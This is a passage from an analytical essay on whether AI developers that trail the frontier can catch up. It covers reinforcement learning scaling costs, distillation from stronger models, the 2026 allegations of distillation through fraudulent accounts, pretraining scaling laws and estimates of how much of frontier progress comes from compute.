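A critic objected that reinforcement learning's inefficiency flattens the curve of scores against compute only if it gets worse as training goes on. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach a given score, the whole curve would move four factors of ten to the right on a logarithmic axis and keep its slope. The next tenfold increase in compute would then bring the same gain as before.

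Ord accepted the point and suggested that lengthening answers could make the scaling worse. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly this way. Ord said his calculation involved some large assumptions, and by itself it accounts for only part of the gap he had estimated.

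The critic agreed that the effect was real but expected it to be smaller. He argued that developers had increased compute much faster than their supply of good problems, and that more problems should restore some of the improvement from added compute. He guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which is still expensive but far less so than a million-fold increase.

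Work on small models gives this some support. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer brought marginal gains for exponentially growing compute, while searching systematically through possible solutions used the compute better. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning, and that the technique has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. xAI's sixfold efficiency gain is an example. On Ord's slope, it would add about 12 points on AIME, which is useful but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

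A different objection is that the exchange rate between reinforcement learning compute and thinking time probably holds for modest differences in training but breaks down for large ones. Taken literally, it implies that a follower with a hundredth of the leader's reinforcement learning compute could catch up by having its model think ten times longer. But extra thinking eventually stops helping, and more training seems to raise the level at which that happens. Ord himself thinks most of the benefit of this training comes from making longer reasoning useful.

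Results from 2026 support Ord's claim that reinforcement learning becomes expensive more than his claim that it is near its limit. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, meaning that each equal gain multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Progress continues but gets more expensive. Cursor's models still improved after its spending on reinforcement learning passed the cost of pretraining. Ord had written that this kind of training was "nearing its effective limit", but he later conceded that the passage came across more strongly than he intended.

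### When the bill catches up

How expensive it is to scale up reinforcement learning depends on how much a developer already spends on it relative to pretraining. If reinforcement learning costs a fraction x of pretraining, making it ten times larger multiplies the total training bill by (1 + 10x) / (1 + x).

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total bill after a tenfold increase |
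|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as large |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, it adds little to what the developer has already spent. Somewhere between 10% and 100%, it becomes one of the model's main costs, and further progress with the same method depends on how many chips the developer has. By their own accounts, DeepSeek had reached the lower end of that range by December 2025, and xAI was probably at the upper end in July 2025.

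For a follower that downloads its base model, reinforcement learning is nearly the whole training cost, so scaling it up tenfold raises the total almost tenfold from the start. The sums are small enough to ignore at first. R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, so ten times as much is about $3 million and a hundred times is $29 million. But if half of Grok 4's estimated 5×10²⁶ operations went into reinforcement learning, that half would cost about $400 million at the price and efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining, or some 1,400 times what R1's reasoning training cost. The real figure would be higher, because chips run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

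Copying the early version gives a follower the method and the rapid initial gains. It doesn't guarantee that the follower can keep up when the leader runs the same method for ten times longer, as OpenAI did with o3 less than three months after R1 came out.

How much this matters depends on the task. DeepSeek stayed close to the frontier in mathematics, where attempts are fairly short and easy to check. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, published four months after GPT-5's release, reports results comparable to GPT-5's on reasoning tests. It also reports gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads for a version that uses longer reasoning. The same paper describes open models as clearly behind on agent tasks, where a single attempt can take hours.

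A follower can also put all its compute into one kind of work. Handy AI reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, against 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. If the 85% figure is right, getting that close in this one field took several times as much compute as the base model. Cursor has partnered with SpaceXAI to train its next model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

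## Copying through a stronger model's outputs

Reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because a model has to generate many bad attempts to find the good ones. A follower can skip much of this work by collecting good answers from a model that already has the ability and training its own model on them. Developers call this *distillation*, the stronger model the *teacher*, and the weaker one the *student*.

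A team assembles questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards bad answers by comparing them with known solutions, running the code, or having another model grade them. It then fine-tunes the student to predict each token of the remaining answers.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1 in November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes the case, drawing on a Reuters review of Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because they can use the stronger model's solution to a hard problem, obtained with one expensive query, in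 every later training run.

### Probabilities, text and corrections

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the two sides are", a teacher might give "equal" 70%, "parallel" 20% and everything else 10% between them. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the whole list. At each position, training reduces the quantity

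Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

A student that trains on text alone gets only the token y that the teacher picked, and training reduces −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student gives that token. With enough text, the student still learns the teacher's probabilities, because a teacher that gives "equal" a 70% probability will write it about 70% of the time. But the student needs many more examples than it would if it trained on the probabilities directly.

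Outsiders can usually train only on the text a stronger model produces. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the information needed to match their models' probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. Anyone can read the probabilities of an open-weight model by running it, although matching them is simplest when teacher and student split text into the same tokens. Some methods are practical only inside one company. For example, Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, so the students saw as much data as the teacher.

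A student model trained only on its teacher's outputs doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates an attempt and the teacher scores each token. The student therefore gets feedback thousands of times per attempt, rather than the single grade it would get in ordinary reinforcement learning. The full version requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so in practice the teacher must be an open-weight model or the developer's own.

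A closed model can still grade or correct a student model's attempts in words. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. According to Interconnects, these grades are extremely unlikely to have been used in a live training run, because DeepSeek's access to Claude was too scattered.

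### R1's students

In the best-documented case, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had made while building R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as ordinary fine-tuning on written samples, so the results show what an outsider could do with text alone, as long as the text includes the teacher's full reasoning. Epoch AI instead describes the method as matching the teacher's full probabilities.

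| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion parameters active per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training was very cheap. Epoch AI estimates the dataset at around 4 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, one pass over it with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $1,200 at the price and efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining. DeepSeek had already spent about $10,000 creating the fine-tuning data.

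The most successful student's base model took a lot of compute to train, though. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, the teacher's base model. Distillation saved the compute needed for reasoning training, and starting from Alibaba's open weights saved the compute needed for pretraining.

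Smaller students lose more on AIME than on MATH, probably because AIME problems take longer chains of reasoning. If a large student got each step right 99.7% of the time and a small one 98.8%, and any error ruined the answer, they would solve 94% and 79% of 20-step problems, but 74% and 30% of 100-step problems. The per-step rates are invented, but the resulting success rates are close to the scores of the largest and smallest students.

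DeepSeek also scored the models on their most common answer across 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The 7-billion-parameter student then scored 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller student could evidently solve most of the same problems, but much less reliably.

Voting doesn't supply missing facts, which may be why scores on GPQA's science questions fall so far. Random guessing on that test gives 25%, and the smallest student scored 33.8%. The table may even overstate the ability of the two smallest students, since they started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

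*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) studied the trade-off more systematically, using students trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities. It found that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. A developer that also has to train the teacher, and wants only one student, should usually skip distillation. A follower is better placed because another company has already paid for the teacher. However, a teacher can be too strong, so that the student learns less from it than from a weaker one.

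### Why imitation used to disappoint

An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), had made distillation look much less promising. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and human raters liked them. But increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement on tests of knowledge and coding.

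More data may not explain the later success. R1's students had about 27 times as much, but the *s1* experiment got a large gain in mathematics from only 1,000 examples.

Two other changes explain it better. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave a result with little reasoning shown, whereas R1's answers run to thousands of tokens and include its checks and corrections. The student models had also improved. Gudibande and colleagues' largest base model was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, compared with up to about 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Yue and colleagues found that base models can already produce good reasoning now and then, and such a model can learn from a few examples to produce it regularly.

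The 2023 result still seems about right for facts. A few thousand worked solutions can be enough to train a model to work through problems in a certain way, but they can't contain most of the facts stored in a larger model.

### How much compute it saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could bring a follower very close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute. It doubted the saving would reach tenfold, except on narrow skills, and called this a weak guess.

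The evidence on narrow skills comes from models trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compared how much pretraining these models and ordinary Qwen2.5 models needed to reach a given score. The models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. A reduction that varies this much between two tests can't be a good guide to general ability, so Epoch AI looked for models that had done well on many tests at once.

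Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained partly by distillation. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the token savings from distillation in this case, because the training also used other methods.

OpenAI's "mini" models are the other example. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Epoch AI concedes that this comparison favors the mini models, since they do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that test recall.

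These savings are hard to add up because Olmo 3's were in tokens and the mini models' were in parameters, and neither converts directly into training compute. Outsiders may also save less than the mini models suggest, because OpenAI could use its own models' full probabilities, which a rival can't get. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model matched the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

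Getting enough data doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a dataset the size of DeepSeek's would cost $40,000. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1 million at the same price. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo and writes Interconnects, thinks making it ten times larger would be very reasonable.

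Lambert sees distillation as a way to buy compute. A laboratory that has money but not enough chips can pay another company to generate training data in its data centre, and it pays only for what it uses. Olmo 3's team also lacked enough chips of its own, and generated data using millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits.

### The accusations of 2026

MiniMax's supposed 100 billion tokens come from an accusation Anthropic made on 23 February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms, to improve their own models. It said the three had mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning on long tasks. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

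Anthropic gave much larger figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and accused more companies.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | — |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
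| Z.ai | — | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | — | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Interconnects judged DeepSeek's February total too small to matter for the company's next model. But it estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek's September figure is about eighty times its February one, so the earlier judgment no longer applies.

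The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data. But a coding agent typically resends the whole earlier conversation with every request, so much of that total would be repeated text. Some exchanges also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and that Alibaba had Claude help build reinforcement learning tasks and research model designs. Such help could speed up a rival's own research even if no student trained on the answers.

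The US government went further than Anthropic in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core" of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

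In a review published in November, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, then training a smaller model on the plans. Chinese companies have built software to automate this work and hired specialists to prepare the data. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though it doesn't tell companies in the documents to distil American models.

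The review is good evidence that distillation is routine in Chinese industry. It is weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the published examples mostly involve smaller students and specific skills, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper came out.

Sources still disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap with the US has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic can see the traffic best, but it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports chip export controls and argues that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for them.

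Lambert doesn't think distillation was crucial to these labs' post-training, and the technical evidence fits his view better than the US government's. A few billion tokens of another model's reasoning can replace a lot of trial and error, but someone still has to pretrain the student model. The Chinese developers' papers also describe large reinforcement learning runs, which distillation can't replace.

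### What distillation can't replace

Large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, because another model's answers don't show where the model being trained goes wrong. A developer that has distilled a good starting point from a stronger model therefore still needs the compute to generate those attempts.

Lambert reports many cases in which training on a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, and he considers finding the right mixture a research problem in itself. A student may also improve more on benchmarks than in real work, because its developer can ask the teacher questions that resemble the tests.

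A student model rarely surpasses its teacher overall, but it can on particular tasks. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems, the team can keep only the correct solutions so that the student never trains on the failures. The team can then combine several teachers and add its own reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks something like this happened inside Anthropic when Claude Sonnet, the mid-sized model, surpassed the larger Opus after learning from it.

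Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be another example. In July 2026 it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the evaluator Arena's text comparison and above the newer Claude Fable 5 in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. If Moonshot did train K3 on Opus's answers, K3 overtook the model it copied, which was by then no longer Anthropic's best.

A leader can also make its outputs less useful for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared two student models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs. The student trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point drop is substantial, but the second student can still program well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's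 newer measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

Copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a follower has to be able to query a model to distil it, and by September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public.

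## Pretraining scale and why knowing the method is not enough

Reinforcement learning and distillation both start from a pretrained base model. The general method of pretraining is publicly known, and researchers have published formulas that predict how good a base model will be from the compute used to train it. Because quality depends on compute, a follower that knows the method but lacks the compute can still be years away from training a comparable model.

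### The scaling law

To measure a base model's loss, a developer gives it text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities, so a better model has a lower loss. If the developer splits its compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss follows a simple curve:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

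C is the training compute. E is a floor, the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. More compute can reduce only the part of the loss above this floor, A × C^(−α), called the *reducible loss*.

The best-known fit comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The fitted loss is L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, and the compute exponent is α = pq / (p + q). With DeepMind's values of p = 0.339 and q = 0.285, α is 0.155, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90 times as much compute.

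That estimate is probably too pessimistic. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate DeepMind's fit and found that the software had stopped before reaching the best fit and that DeepMind's paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. The corrected constants, which Pearce and Song (2024) list along with the originals in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give an α of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

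Small reductions in loss have gone along with large gains in ability. With the corrected constants, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP ends at a loss of 1.96, and a run a hundred times larger ends at 1.88. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 14% to 15%, and it could never go above about 16%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

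These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, which used models of up to about 16 billion parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that substantial evidence supports the Chinchilla form, but that other researchers have proposed other forms.

Scaling laws have predicted results well, though. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. A follower can use the same method to find out, for very little money, how good a model it can't afford to train would be.

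Developers also use the laws to decide how to divide their compute between model size and training text, and a mistake can waste much of it. A 2020 law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Chinchilla implied about 3.2 times as much of each. Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to the 2020 study's use of small models and its failure to count some of their parameters. Between the two papers, developers trained models that were too large on too little text. With the corrected constants, a model four times too large for a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP wastes about half of that budget. Learning the right ratio from a paper can therefore help a follower as much as doubling its chips, though it gains on the leader only until the leader learns it too.

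### A better recipe moves the curve

The constants in a scaling law are specific to the training recipe and dataset. A developer that finds a better recipe moves to a new curve, but still needs more compute to make further progress along it.

As Magic raised its pretraining compute from 10²² to 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, its loss on private code fell from 0.222 to 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte of text. The 10²³ run matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The 10²⁴ run cost about $4 million, and Magic calculates that reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. A rival that obtained Magic's recipe would save most of the $100 million but would still have to spend the $4 million, and more than that for the next improvement.

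OpenAI's recent models may also have moved to a better curve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster.

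The sudden drop suggests better methods, a jump in the size of OpenAI's runs, or both. Steady growth in compute wouldn't produce it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With a fixed recipe and an α of 0.178, that growth would cut the reducible loss by a quarter each year, so each year's drop would be smaller than the last.

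### How long a run takes

A follower that knows the recipe still has to do the arithmetic. The time this takes is

T = C / (n × s × u)

where n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of one chip and u is *utilisation*, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. An H800, the chip DeepSeek used, can do about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run job. By the same measure DeepSeek-V3's pretraining reached about 35%.

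The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If "nearly" means 9×10²⁶, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need

9×10²⁶ / (2,048 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 1.1×10⁹ seconds

which is 35 years. A cluster of 200,000 such chips would need about 130 days.

| Number of H800s | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3×10²⁴ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5×10²⁶) | GPT-6 Astra (9×10²⁶) |
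|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 47 days | 20 years | 35 years |
| 20,000 | 5 days | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 200,000 | 12 hours | 73 days | 130 days |

The GPT-6 Astra run would take about 630 million chip-hours in every row, which would cost about $1.3 billion at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips would shorten the run in every row, but a developer with a hundredth of the chips would still take a hundred times as long.

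A follower also can't catch up just by training for longer. If it spent two years on a run the size of Grok 4's while frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger than its own by the time it finished. The leaders have also been lengthening their runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects overall growth to slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

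### How much of the frontier comes from compute

Pretraining compute clearly matters, but a scaling law for a single recipe can't tell us how much of the difference between real models comes from compute and how much from better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They then fitted the regression

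ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a right answer, which avoids the problem that scores can't go above 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures lasting differences between companies. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model.

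A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. The other terms can be converted into compute at the same rate. For example, the period term for roughly the last nine months of the data is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer at the start of the sample would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also varied a lot, even after allowing for their release dates. Among the main developers' models, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match the performance of one at the 90th percentile.

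Compute still accounted for most of the performance of frontier models, because it had grown so much. According to Mertens and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, summarised as 80–90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

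Among major developers' models, the compute needed for the smallest ones that could score at least 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

| Change in log-odds due to | Best model, Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%, Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
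| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% was specific to individual models.

### How far to trust the 80–90%

The regression is least informative about the most important frontier companies. It estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error is so large that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to more than 500. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI have the same problem. Mertens and colleagues found good evidence of secret sauce at Microsoft and Nvidia, but they could not tell from their data whether OpenAI had any.

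The slope is also less certain than it looks. When Mertens and colleagues used only the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. At that rate, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The shared efficiency gain in that half is about 50-fold. These figures are rough because that half contains only 61 models, but those models are the closest to the frontier.

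The compute figures are also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times parameters times tokens, but for 16 models, mostly closed ones, they had to use an outside website's estimates, which they call substantially uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 4×10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would add 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total.

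Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models and again found that compute was the main driver. This check has a problem of its own. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with a listed compute of about 6×10²⁵ FLOP. That number fits the model's 671 billion total parameters, when each token uses only 37 billion of them, so it is nearly twenty times too high. With the right figure, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. (Correcting every mixture-of-experts model and refitting the regression would change the slope too, so a quarter is only a rough guess.)

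The count also excludes compute used to train a teacher model, which matters a great deal for the 50-fold fall. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left, with the original as teacher. The compute listed for Minitron corresponds to about 100 billion tokens, which covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, using about 7×10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2 used. Minitron took very little extra compute because Nvidia already had the larger model, but a developer starting from nothing would have needed more compute than was used for Flan-UL2, the model Minitron supposedly improved on.

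Mertens and colleagues explicitly include teacher models in their definition of secret sauce, so part of what they measure as efficiency is someone else's compute. Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, probably benefited from OpenAI's compute in the same way.

Even with perfect figures, a regression like this couldn't prove that compute caused the gains. Developers with the most chips also tend to have more researchers, better data and more room for experiments. The developer term removes these differences only if they stay constant as training runs grow. Some techniques also work better at larger scale, and their benefit shows up in the regression as an effect of compute.

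The results also depend on the test. Knowledge helps on MMLU-Pro, and models pick it up mostly in pretraining. On the hardest MATH problems, compute's share at the frontier was slightly lower, at 73–75%, and the spread between models of similar origin was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't count the compute those models use while reasoning. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The omission matters more now than in early 2025. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica points out, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

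The 2026 figures also don't fit well with the claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier progress. According to IT之家, some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, while GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about nine times that amount. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. Compute was probably the largest single reason the best models improved up to early 2025, but 80–90% looks too high, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure to a model released today.

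### Starting from another developer's base model

A follower can avoid the cost of pretraining if someone else has published a suitable base model. Building on such models is common. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 of the models on a public leaderboard were built on just 211 base models.

A follower that starts from DeepSeek-V3's base model avoids both a $5.3 million pretraining run and the risk that a long run goes wrong. Epoch AI counts a base model's training compute toward the total for any model built on it, and lists fine-tuning compute separately. The total for a model that a small team fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars can therefore exceed 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

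But the follower is limited to the best base model that someone has released. Magic notes that the base models for Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't openly available. When it compared its own work with the latest open-weight base models in September 2026, the Moonshot model it used was Kimi K2, although the newer Kimi K3 was already out.

Continuing to pretrain an open base model saves little compute if the target is far above it. Suppose a leader has used DeepSeek-V3's recipe for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A follower that starts from DeepSeek-V3 has 0.7% of that compute. It would still need the other 99.3%, even if every later operation were as useful as in a fresh run. Using the corrected exponent, DeepSeek-V3's reducible loss would be about 2.4 times the leader's.

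Post-training can hide this gap for a while. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a developer can raise a model's scores without a better base. A follower with an open-weight base and good reinforcement learning can therefore overtake a leader's older models, or match its current ones on particular tasks. But the leader can apply the same training to a stronger base, and experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that it would then reach a higher performance ceiling, and with less reinforcement learning compute.

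The follower benefits whenever someone releases a better base model, but it can't control when that happens. To move sooner, it has to pretrain its own model. This can sometimes be done without a frontier budget, since Magic's $4 million run produced a model that did better than every open-weight base model Magic tested. But the follower would need a recipe as good as Magic's, which came from tens of separate changes to the model design, the training method and the data.

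## Algorithmic ideas that pay off only at scale, and the cost of research

Someone has to discover a better technique before followers can copy it, and discovering it takes compute too. The compute needed to discover a technique is easy to confuse with the compute needed to use it and the compute a developer must have before it makes much difference. For a single technique, these three amounts can differ by a factor of thousands.

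Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that their published experiments used about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. At the price and efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining, that much compute would cost about $65. Using the design takes no extra compute, because a developer trains a Transformer instead of some other network. But its advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run, so the developers with the most chips gained the most from it.

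### An advantage that grows with the training run

Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs by treating the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute instead of a single number. A technique is scale-dependent if its gain rises with compute instead of giving small and large developers the same multiplier.

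Small LSTMs and Transformers were trained on the same web text, and a scaling law was fitted to each architecture. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

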